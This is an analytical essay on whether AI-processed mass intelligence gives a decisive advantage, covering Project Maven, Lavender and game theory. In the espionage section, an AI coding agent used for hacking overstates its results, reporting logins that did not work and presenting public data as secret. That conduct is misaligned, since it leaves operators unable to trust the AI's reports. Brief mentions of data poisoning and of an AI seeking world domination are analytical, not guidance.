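# Does gathering large amounts of information on an adversary give an AI-enabled actor a decisive advantage?

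## What would it mean for information to be decisive?

A side has an information advantage when it knows more about its opponent than the opponent knows about it. This is attractive because of the intuition that an opponent cannot beat you if you can see everything it does. A defender who watches an attack forming can move reserves to meet it, and an attacker who knows where the other side parks its aircraft can destroy them on the ground. Satellites, drones, phones and intercepted messages now yield far more data than human analysts can process, and artificial intelligence (AI) can process much of it. Many strategists and technologists therefore expect the side with the most data on its opponent, and the AI to analyse it, to win.

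Testing that expectation requires tighter definitions. Strictly, an information advantage means knowing more that is true, relevant and timely about the opponent than the opponent knows about you. In *Statement Before the House Armed Services Committee*, Cebrowski (1999), then president of the US Naval War College, said that the difference between one's own knowledge and the adversary's was what counted, and that no force would ever reach, or need to reach, 100 percent on relevance, accuracy and timeliness.

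An advantage is decisive if it is large enough for an actor to impose its aims on an opponent no matter how the opponent responds. A force that can win only if its enemy doesn't respond does not have a decisive advantage, however much it knows about that enemy.

Some writers include military dominance in the definition of information dominance. Libicki (1997), in *Information Dominance*, defined his subject as superiority in information "sufficient to afford its possessors military dominance". Under that definition, information dominance is always decisive, so no war could provide evidence to the contrary. Libicki acknowledged part of the difficulty: one air force can keep another on the ground, but one side's knowledge does not usually stop the other side from using its own. A modern army also needs much more information just to function than a militia does.

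### Winning a battle, a war, the world

Soldiers distinguish between the tactical level of war (single engagements), the operational level (campaigns) and the strategic level (what the war is for, and whether the means fit the aim). An information advantage at one level does not necessarily carry over to the next. Libicki gives examples of a tactical and an operational advantage from the 1991 Gulf War. At the tactical level, American radar aircraft spotted Iraqi tank platoons on the road to the Saudi town of Khafji, and coalition forces destroyed them piecemeal. At the operational level, the coalition organised its "left hook", a wide swing to the west, without Iraq noticing.

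At the strategic level, the knowledge that matters is what each side wants, why, and how badly. In Somalia in the early 1990s, for example, American forces could see objects from great distances, but Libicki judged that their adversaries understood the campaign and the politics better. American troops left in 1994. He concluded that tactical information superiority can rarely save a poor strategy.

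The Gulf War also shows that a military advantage can be decisive for a limited goal. The coalition set out to expel Iraq from Kuwait and did so, and nothing the Iraqi army tried prevented it, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined a stricter term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead in technology and other strengths sufficient for complete world domination. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that domination may require more than the ability to destroy, since the winner would have to be safe from attack afterwards.

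Real examples of a decisive advantage are hard to find. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened the idea to an online reading group, where one member proposed the early American monopoly on the atomic bomb, arguing that the United States might have ruled the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and kept building bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle the argument because the attack never happened. But it does show that Bostrom's standard is much higher than winning a war, so evidence that good intelligence wins battles, or even wars, doesn't show that it could give an actor control of the world.

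### Whose advantage, and what kind of information

The actor may be a state, which usually has both the sensors and the weapons. It may be a company, which can hold richer records on individuals than most governments do but has no army, so it must sell its knowledge, share it with someone who can use force, or use it to influence people and markets. In scenarios like Bostrom's, it may be an AI system acting on its own behalf. The opponent may be an army, an insurgency, a rival firm, or a protest movement.

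Information about an opponent also differs from technology stolen from one, though people call both "stolen data". Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb in 1945. This helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner, but it did not tell Stalin where American bombers would be in a war or what President Truman would order them to do. A stolen design makes the thief stronger and stays useful for years, even if the two sides never fight, while knowing where a tank battalion is helps only against that battalion and only until it moves. Some information is useful in both ways (the plans of a radar help an engineer to copy it and also to jam it), but the claim at issue is about knowledge of the opponent.

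### From battlespace knowledge to analytic superiority

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the modern claim its best-known form. His argument opens *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (Libicki and Johnson, 1995), a collection of essays edited for the National Defense University. Owens began with equipment that the Pentagon was buying piece by piece. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), meaning the sensors, intercepts and analysis by which a force learns about its opponent, would watch a wide area continuously in any weather. Command and communications systems would use this information to build an understanding of the battle and assign each task to the unit best placed for it. Precision weapons would then strike, and the sensors would observe the damage so that the next strike started from better knowledge than the last. The whole cycle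 would run faster than the opponent could make decisions.

Owens called this a "system of systems" and called its product dominant battlespace knowledge. He expected American forces to have a growing lead over any opponent in understanding "everything of military significance in any arena". When critics objected that opponents fight back, he answered that the same technology would let Americans learn and adapt faster than the enemy. He granted that earlier military revolutions, such as the German blitzkrieg, had eventually lost their advantage, but argued that it had been worth having while it lasted.

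A year later, Owens (1996) made the boldest version of the claim in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems*, though he said he was not promising omniscience. He borrowed terms from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who wrote about the fog of war (uncertainty) and friction (the small failures that pile up in any operation). Owens wrote that the side that significantly reduces fog and friction relative to its opponent "will win". In that sentence, he set no condition on the size of either army or on what they are fighting about.

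Libicki's own chapter in the 1995 volume was much more cautious. He asked what American forces could plausibly see by about 2008 in a box 200 nautical miles on each side. A modern force needs to know each tank's position to within the lethal radius of the munition that will hit it, not just that a column is moving. A single image of the box in eight spectral bands, at a resolution of ten centimetres, would take almost a hundred trillion bytes, and it would go out of date whenever something moved. Sensors would therefore have to report only what looked interesting, with one sensor cueing another to look closer. This filtering could miss an attack in an unexpected place, and Libicki's examples were the German attack through the Ardennes and the American landing at Inchon, both of which came where the defender had largely ruled them out. He thought the United States could probably stop most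 armoured invasions across a border, but he expected a clever adversary to respond by scattering its forces until precision weapons cost too much to use on them.

At the turn of the century, Owens was still predicting that commanders would soon see everything of military significance in the combat zone. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) respond in *Military Deception* that AI may help those who hide more than those who search. Schrage (2001), in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, raised a different objection to Owens's book *Lifting the Fog of War*, which was that people who see the same thing still disagree about what to do. Currency and bond traders, he observed, share nearly perfect data and still take opposite sides of every trade. He also recalled April 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard, even though the crew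 of a radar aircraft supervising the area had the sort of clear picture that Owens wanted for everyone.

Network-centric warfare, the other doctrine of the decade, emphasized sharing information. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century* dates the drive for it to the invasion of Grenada in 1983, when the American services found that their radios were incompatible and one soldier reportedly used his calling card at a public telephone to call in an air strike. Cebrowski, the doctrine's leading advocate, held that power came from linking well-informed forces that were geographically far apart. He said information superiority "has value only when translated into timely action", and he showed Congress the figures for one high-quality weapon used against moving targets. Even at longer range, it hit about 60 percent of the time if the order to fire came instantly,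 but it was practically useless if command and control added a delay of 13 minutes or more, which he said was common.

Cebrowski's best evidence was an exercise off Korea in October 1998. The Navy sent its sensor data directly to Army helicopters hunting simulated North Korean special-forces boats. The number of boats that got through unengaged fell by a factor of ten, and the job took 15 percent fewer forces. That is a large effect for a change in who receives the data. But the exercise mixed real and simulated forces, and no real adversary had the chance to change its methods in response. Cebrowski expected real adversaries to respond by spending more on cover, deception, stealth and mobility.

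By 2003 the idea of dominant knowledge was so established in American planning that McMaster, in *Crack in the Foundation*, a US Army War College study, identified it as the assumption underlying the whole programme of defence transformation. He judged the assumption unsound. Meanwhile, the ambition had spread from tracking armies to tracking individuals. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Total Information Awareness programme to search government and commercial records together for traces of terrorist planning. Congress ended its funding in 2003. The programme was meant to find a handful of plotters among millions of innocent people, which is a very different task from finding tanks in a desert.

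Chinese strategists have their own term for information dominance, *zhi xinxi quan*, modelled on the phrase for command of the air, and they now write of "intelligentized" war. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, explain the sequence that Xi Jinping laid down in 2020. Mechanization gives the army enough modern weapons. Informatization connects those weapons and collects digital data from them. This eventually produces more data than people can manage, so intelligentization uses AI to manage the data and speed up decisions.

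Wang and colleagues at RAND read more than 100 articles from 16 journals tied to the Chinese military, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Many focus on the kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target through deciding on and carrying out a strike to assessing the damage. AI is supposed to make this sequence faster, larger in scale and cheaper. The articles also describe scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know little about AI. The RAND team concedes that journal articles are an imperfect guide to what an army does, but these leave little doubt that the Chinese military aims to improve its kill chain with AI.

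Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a US strategy to link the sensors and forces of every service with the help of AI. Huelss (2024), in *Transcending the fog of war*, places it in the long effort to use technology to lift Clausewitz's fog of war. In its summary of the strategy, which Huelss quotes, the Pentagon describes the purpose as delivering "information advantage at the speed of relevance".

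### The case for analytic superiority

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, is the most recent full statement of the doctrine. Robert Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman is a strategist at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. They think militaries are competing for the most advanced AI when they should be competing for "analytic superiority". They define this as the advantage a force gains from its ability to collect and process data, build models from the data and deploy the models in military systems, while it degrades or denies the adversary's ability to do the same.

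Their first reason is that data have never been worth much without a method for using them. In the Second World War, British radar supplied the positions of German bombers, and controllers used a simple rule, the "Tizzy angle", to plot the fighters' course. The rule cut minutes from the time needed to set a course and helped raise the interception rate to about 90 percent when controllers knew the bombers' altitude. They argue that models are now used at every level of a modern force, from drone cameras to intelligence reports, and that the growth in data and computing power has made analysis the critical element in both combat and intelligence. One of their examples is Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to apply machine learning to intelligence.

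A further reason is that a model depends on several groups of people before it changes anything in the field. They must build the computing infrastructure, obtain and clean the data, train the model, and fit the result into a weapon or a routine. In armed forces, these people tend to work in separate units that barely cooperate. Any of the steps can fail, and an enemy can attack any of them, for instance by poisoning the data. So the advantage goes to the force that manages the whole sequence under one strategy. Some writers consider a working model in the field more useful than a better one in the laboratory.

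This is where Grossman and Goldman part company with the urge to collect everything. They do describe "total data" strategies, among them China's social credit system and Google's effort to organise the world's information. Their military example is the Real Time Regional Gateway, which the NSA deployed in Iraq in 2007 against roadside bombs. It merged intercepts with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground, and it cut the time for information to reach soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. (Goldman's employer built the system, and the source they cite for it is an NSA announcement. The gain they report is in speed, not in bombings prevented.)

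They contrast this with the Ukrainian drones of 2024, whose software locked onto a patch of pixels in the camera image and steered to the target after Russian jamming had cut the radio link. The drones needed a good model in the right place, but no vast archive of data. They conclude that "larger is not necessarily better". Better data can substitute for more data, and small specialised models often match large ones in their own domain. Good data are also scarce in warfare.

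In the examples in Grossman and Goldman's article, analytic superiority gives one side an edge, sometimes a short one, rather than the "victory" in the title. In 2025 Russia regained the advantage in drones by guiding them through fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Grossman and Goldman close with an imagined war between one side that uses the latest frontier models for command and logistics and another that runs small, adequate models on networked mobile phones. They ask which side would have the advantage but don't answer.

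### Six premises

For information on an opponent to be decisive, a chain of six things has to be true.

1. The actor can collect the data. Its sensors, intercepts, informants and purchased records must reach the opponent's relevant activities.
2. AI turns the data into true and timely knowledge. Libicki's hundred trillion bytes are of no use to a commander until something picks out the tank, correctly, before it moves.
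3. The knowledge covers what matters, including intentions. A tank across the border declares its purpose; a pickup truck does not.
4. The holder has the means to act on what it knows, with enough weapons, people or legal powers within reach, and with a command able to agree on their use.
5. The opponent cannot adapt in time. It may hide, scatter, deceive or change its plan, but too late or too little to cancel the advantage.
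6. The resulting gains settle the conflict. Destroyed targets or arrested leaders must add up to the holder's aims, and the opponent must be unable to fight on regardless.

The claim fails if any one of its six premises fails, which makes it more demanding than it sounds. If each premise independently had a 90 percent chance of holding in a given conflict, all six would hold together only about 53 percent of the time. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because real premises are not independent. A single successful deception, for example, can both corrupt the actor's knowledge and give the opponent time to adapt.

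Information can still be useful if one of the premises fails. It can save lives, shorten a campaign or tip an even fight without enabling an actor to impose its aims whatever the opponent does. Whether information is decisive may also depend on the level and the opponent. The same sensors might satisfy all six premises against an armoured column in open desert but fail the third against the men in the pickup truck.

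## What does AI add to the collection and analysis of mass data?

AI most directly affects the first two premises, collecting the data and turning it into true and timely knowledge. People could once turn the data into knowledge by hand. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war against Saddam Hussein, records 3,200 hours of full-motion video over 720 hours of operations. On average, four or five cameras were running at once, which a shift of analysts could watch. Later in Iraq and Afghanistan, cameras outnumbered the analysts trained to watch them. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research organisation, some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

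Satellites made the backlog worse. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the images Maxar's satellites took in a single day. At that rate Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts, working every day of the year, to keep up. Analysts also spent much of their time assembling data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that this used to take 97 percent of his and his colleagues' time, leaving 3 percent for analysis.

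The first thing AI offers, then, is the use of data that armed forces already have.

### How Maven turns feeds into targets

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video using AI. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. The main product, the Maven Smart System, now supports the whole kill chain, from finding a target to assessing the strike, and American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

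The system first takes in data from many sources and puts it all on one map. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many of these came from equipment with its own data format, and analysts used to compare them by carrying printouts between terminals.

Computer-vision models then search the images for objects they have learned to recognise from labelled examples and draw a yellow box around each one. As Grossman and Goldman explain, such a model produces a score, and the system acts when the score crosses a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and a lower one catches more real targets but also mistakes more harmless objects, such as farm trucks, for targets.

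After software detects a vehicle in a video frame, it has to link that detection to other records. It may need to work out whether the truck in this morning's video is the one that a radar followed last night, or whether two phone numbers and a face belong to the same man. Linked records allow "pattern-of-life" analysis, which builds a picture of somebody's routine movements. This was among Maven's aims, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes. A wrong link is serious because it gives an innocent driver somebody else's history. Combining several sources can catch such errors, for example when the phone linked to a truck turns out to be in another town.

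Next, an operator picks a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or guns that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. The software improves how operators act on knowledge, the fourth premise, as much as how they acquire it.

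The newest layer is a large language model, which lets an analyst ask questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that these models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the same agency credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CSIS takes both figures from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and neither measures accuracy.

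A government that buys its analysis from a company can lose part of it in a contract dispute, at least until it finds another supplier. Until 2026, the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon then told its vendors to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is challenging the decision in court.

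### Do 20 people now do the work of 2,000?

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. This is the most quoted measure of what Maven saves, and CSIS repeats it as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

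Probasco's policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes how the corps got the software built through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. She gives no metric for the "performance" that the corps matched, such as targets processed per hour or the share correctly identified, and she cites no source for the figure of 2,000.

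Probasco's figure looks too large for a targeting cell. According to the Air Force summary, the entire air operations center had a staff of 1,966 on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. Probasco doesn't say where her figure comes from, but if this is the source, it covers a headquarters that ran an air campaign of more than 41,000 sorties. Hunting urgent targets was a small part of that campaign. Over the 30 days, aircraft flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, which meant leaders, terrorists and suspected weapons of mass destruction, and another 686 against mobile or otherwise important targets, for a total of a little over one mission an hour.

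The figure of 20 may also be too low. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Probasco doesn't say whether the figure includes the engineers.

A large saving in labour is still plausible, because much of the old work was moving data around. But the exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, so they tested how fast a staff works, not how well it would recognise an enemy trying to avoid recognition. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. The Army hopes eventually to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If a cell of 20 divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

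### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's army has reportedly gone further and let software write the list of targets. The idea appeared in *The Human–Machine Team*, whose pseudonymous author later turned out to be the head of an Israeli intelligence unit, according to The Conversation. In a passage reprinted by Progressive Hub, he wanted machines to relieve a "human bottleneck" that included both finding and approving targets. Maven's designers mostly describe the bottleneck in finding them.

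Most of what is public about the Israeli systems comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) marks buildings, dozens a day according to Common Dreams, while Lavender marks people. Six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting described Lavender to Abraham. As Fortune (2024) summarises their account, it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics the person matched. The data behind it included some civil defence workers. A high score made someone a potential target, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted the army when a listed man came home, often to his family.

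The officers said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said he or his colleagues normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

The 10 percent error rate has to describe the list itself, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly on it at its longest. If Lavender had misjudged a tenth of everyone it scored, in a territory of about two million people, it would have made some 200,000 errors, more than five times the length of the list. The rate doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed. The review could not have caught many of the mistakes, because it checked whether the target was male, and a civilian man would pass. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the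 account is right, much of the speed came from giving up the review, which an army can do without AI.

The army disputes the account. It says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, observed that the army's statement did not deny that Lavender exists. According to Sumability's summary of the news coverage, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, the army denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before each strike. Both statements could be true if the army counts an officer's signature as the identification. The officers who spoke to Abraham are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said.

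### Why most alarms are false when targets are rare

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough among everything searched (a low base rate).

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, and a detector classifies both launchers and other vehicles correctly 99 percent of the time. It flags 99 of the 100 launchers. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 vehicles, which produces 9,999 false alarms. The commander now has 10,098 alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 is a launcher.

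Suppose a second, equally accurate sensor checks every vehicle the first one flagged and makes its mistakes independently. It confirms 98 of the 99 launchers and wrongly confirms about 100 of the 9,999 other vehicles, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. The odds that any given vehicle was a launcher started at 1 to 9,999. Each independent sensor that flags a vehicle multiplies those odds by 99 (the 99 percent chance of flagging a launcher divided by the 1 percent chance of flagging something else). Two sensors bring the odds to about even, and a third would bring them to about 97 to 1. This multiplication is a good mathematical argument for fusing sources.

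The second sensor helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's, and it would add nothing if the two shared every mistake. A tanker truck of the same length and shape as a launcher, for example, might fool both. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms is a vehicle like this, about 1,000 false alarms survive the second check, along with 1 percent of the remaining 9,000 or so. The 98 launchers are then among nearly 1,200 alarms, and only 8 percent of the alarms are real.

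| Search | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 1,000,000 vehicles | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 98 | about 100 | 49% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of the false alarms shared | 98 | about 1,090 | 8% |
| One detector, 10,000 vehicles, all 100 launchers among them | 99 | 99 | 50% |

Shared errors are common in practice. Two cameras fail together in fog, and two models that learned from the same images tend to make the same mistakes. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys all hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. A person who glances at a picture after the software has drawn a box on it isn't an independent sensor either. An opponent can also cause shared errors deliberately,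 by building decoys with the right shape and heat to fool several sensors at once.

More data on suspected targets helps, as does information about where to look, but more data on everything else mostly creates extra work. The last row of the table shows the benefit of knowing where to look. If an informant reveals that all 100 launchers are in one district with 10,000 vehicles, a single detector does as well there as two independent sensors do across the whole country. Adding 9,000,000 more vehicles to the search, none of them launchers, would produce another 90,000 false alarms and no new targets.

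How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. A military might tolerate 10,000 false alarms a month if each one only sends a drone for a second look, but it could not sensibly fire a missile at each one.

### Early Maven in Somalia

Few outsiders have been able to check whether AI makes targeting more accurate in war, because armed forces rarely disclose which strikes used it. In a study for Airwars published in November 2026, Shabibi tried to get around this secrecy by comparing Airwars' records from the two years before December 2017 with those from the two years after. According to Manson, Maven's computer vision reached the American special-forces base at Baledogle in Somalia that month.

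Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that strikes attributed to American forces rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly 1 in 7 before Maven to more than 1 in 5 afterwards.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the additional strikes and about 19 reflect the higher toll per strike. A tool built to find targets faster could explain the additional strikes, but so could a change in policy. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed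 an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could also now approve strikes, and the military increased its use of private contractors.

The new, looser rules took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven mixes strict and loose rules, while the period after it has only loose ones. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar campaign under the same rules without Maven, and nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes involved the software. Shabibi therefore can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the rules.

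The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars, which grades local reports by credibility, estimates in *US Forces in Somalia* that the whole American campaign since 2007 has killed 91 to 167 civilians, while American forces have confirmed 5 deaths. Several armed forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can lead trackers to attribute another force's strike to the United States.

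In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version published by The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that. They are evidence against confident claims of benefit, such as a Palantir spokesperson's statement to the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but they are weak evidence that Maven itself caused deaths. The software was also at an early stage. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, although she doesn't tie that figure to Somalia, and the developers had trained the models on drone footage from there.

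A case from Syria in 2019 shows a different kind of failure. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the village of Barisha, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends, both killed, were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine who was inside or why they were there.

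### Espionage by AI agents

Maven is used to analyze what sensors collect, but AI can also do some of the collecting by breaking into an opponent's computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the group used the company's coding agent to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against companies and government agencies, while human operators stepped in for a few important decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also sorted the stolen material by intelligence value, so the same system did both the collection and the first round of analysis.

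A shortage of skilled hackers, like the shortage of trained analysts, has limited how many targets a spy agency can work on at once. AI agents loosen that limit. They can also obtain information that cameras can't, such as plans, staff lists and private messages. But Anthropic found that the agent sometimes overstated its results. It reported obtaining login details that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators still had to check its output. Anthropic could observe the campaign unusually well because the group was using its product, but this also means that outsiders depend heavily on the company's account.

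Both sides can use the same kind of agent, though. Cheaper espionage will let each side learn more about the other, and the one that defends its own networks better will gain an advantage over the other.

### What cheap prediction makes valuable

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain these limits in general terms in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat machine learning as a fall in the cost of prediction, meaning the use of available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. When something becomes cheap, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap cars made roads more valuable. Prediction needs data and judgment, so both become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. By judgment they mean deciding what the prediction is for and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

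When two sensors have flagged a vehicle and the chance that it is a launcher is even, a commander deciding whether to fire must also weigh what the launcher might do in the next hour, who is standing near it, and what harm a mistake would do. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that war tends to lack the plentiful data and clear goals often found in business. They expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated organisations, because someone has to manage the data and make the judgments, and they expect enemies to attack both the data and the judgments. They therefore doubt that AI will bring rapid robotic wars or decisive shifts in military power.

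Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models were in wide military use, and the models of 2026 weaken parts of their argument. The data problem they described was partly one of format, and a language model can read the interrogation notes, intercepted chats and captured documents that once needed a person to code them. Language models can also do some of the work that seemed to require human judgment. Batir told Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, which goes well beyond identifying trucks in images.

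Good data about an enemy is still scarce. Grossman and Goldman note that language models became so good at writing computer code partly because there were huge numbers of examples online and because it is fairly easy to check whether code is right. Warfare offers few examples and few ways to check an answer. An army may never learn whether its estimate of an enemy commander's plan was correct, which leaves it with nothing to correct the model against. They add that language models make their errors in fluent, well-organised prose, so these errors are harder to notice than an image-recognition system's mistake, such as a yellow box drawn around a haystack.

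AI does not make it easier to choose what to value either. A model can estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but somebody with authority has to decide how many are acceptable. As the process speeds up, people increasingly make that decision in advance by setting thresholds and rules of engagement, so a single change affects every strike that follows. Relaxing the rules for Somalia was one such decision, and it may have mattered more than the software.

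So Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim holds in a narrower form than they gave it. AI has taken over much of the reading and some of the interpretation, while accurate data and people who can catch mistakes have become more valuable. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of the Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) similarly urged the department to curate its datasets carefully and teach analysts where an AI system is likely to fail. They also warned that analysts who lean on AI may lose their skill at making sense of raw information, and proposed special datasets to practise on.

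## How much force can information replace?

Even perfect knowledge of an opponent is useless to a side that cannot act on it, so the fourth premise requires the means to act. But good information can also reduce the means a side needs. How much it reduces them depends on the strength of the two sides.

### A game with two sites

Suppose a defender has two sites, each worth 10. The attacker chooses where to send its units, and the defender places its own without seeing that choice. A site falls if the attackers there outnumber the defenders.

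With one unit on each side, the attacker chooses at random, and the defender guesses right half the time and loses 5 on average. A defender that knows the attacker's choice always meets the attack and loses nothing, so the information is worth 5.

The information becomes worthless if the attacker gets a second unit. If the two attacking units split up, the lone defender can save only one site, and if they stay together, they outnumber it wherever it stands. If the defender gets the extra unit instead, it posts one at each site and loses nothing, so it doesn't need to know the attacker's choice.

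| Attackers | Defenders | Average loss without information | Loss with information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Information changes the result only when the forces of the informed side are neither hopeless nor ample.

Even between equal forces, information about an opponent's plan helps only if that plan depends on secrecy. In *On Intelligence Part I*, Denzel (2020), a Marine Corps intelligence officer, describes a game in which two players each spread six units over three fronts. The larger force wins a front, and whoever wins more fronts wins the game. Denzel lists three possible layouts: 1-2-3, 1-1-4 and 2-2-2, with the first two in any order. A player who sees the opponent choose 1-2-3 can reply with 2-3-1 and win two fronts, and the same reply beats 1-1-4. But none of the layouts beats 2-2-2, so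 a player who spreads its units evenly cannot lose, even if the opponent knows its plan.

A general result underlies these games. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, extra information never lowers the payoff that its holder can guarantee, because the holder can always ignore the information and use any strategy it had before.

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem about a single person choosing between two sources of information. The first source is at least as useful as the second for every decision exactly when the second is equivalent to a garbled copy of the first. Most pairs of sources aren't related this way, so which one is better depends on the decision. For example, a satellite may be better for counting tanks, and an informant for learning when they will move.

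### When knowing more makes things worse

Wars are not zero-sum, because both sides would usually prefer to avoid some of the destruction. In games that are not zero-sum, having more information can leave a player worse off, because the other player behaves differently once it knows about the first player's information.

Suppose Ann and Bob bet on a coin that has already landed. Ann calls heads or tails aloud, and then Bob calls. If the calls match, each gets 2. If they differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the coin, Bob does best to call the opposite of Ann, and each gets 3 on average. If Ann looks at the coin and Bob knows that she has looked, he copies her, and each gets 2. If she looks in secret, Bob still calls the opposite and she gets 6. Compared with not looking, Ann gains 3 on average by looking in secret but loses 1 if Bob knows she has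 looked.

Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) studied the value of information in strategic conflicts of this kind. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can hurt everyone. If a town's residents learn which house will burn down before they have insured one another, nobody will insure that house and nobody else needs insurance, so they lose the chance to share the risk. Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir (2003) showed that all players gain from more information in games where a single outcome is best for everyone, which isn't the case in war.

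In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that private information can lead to war. War is costly, so there should normally be a settlement both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to find it is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them.

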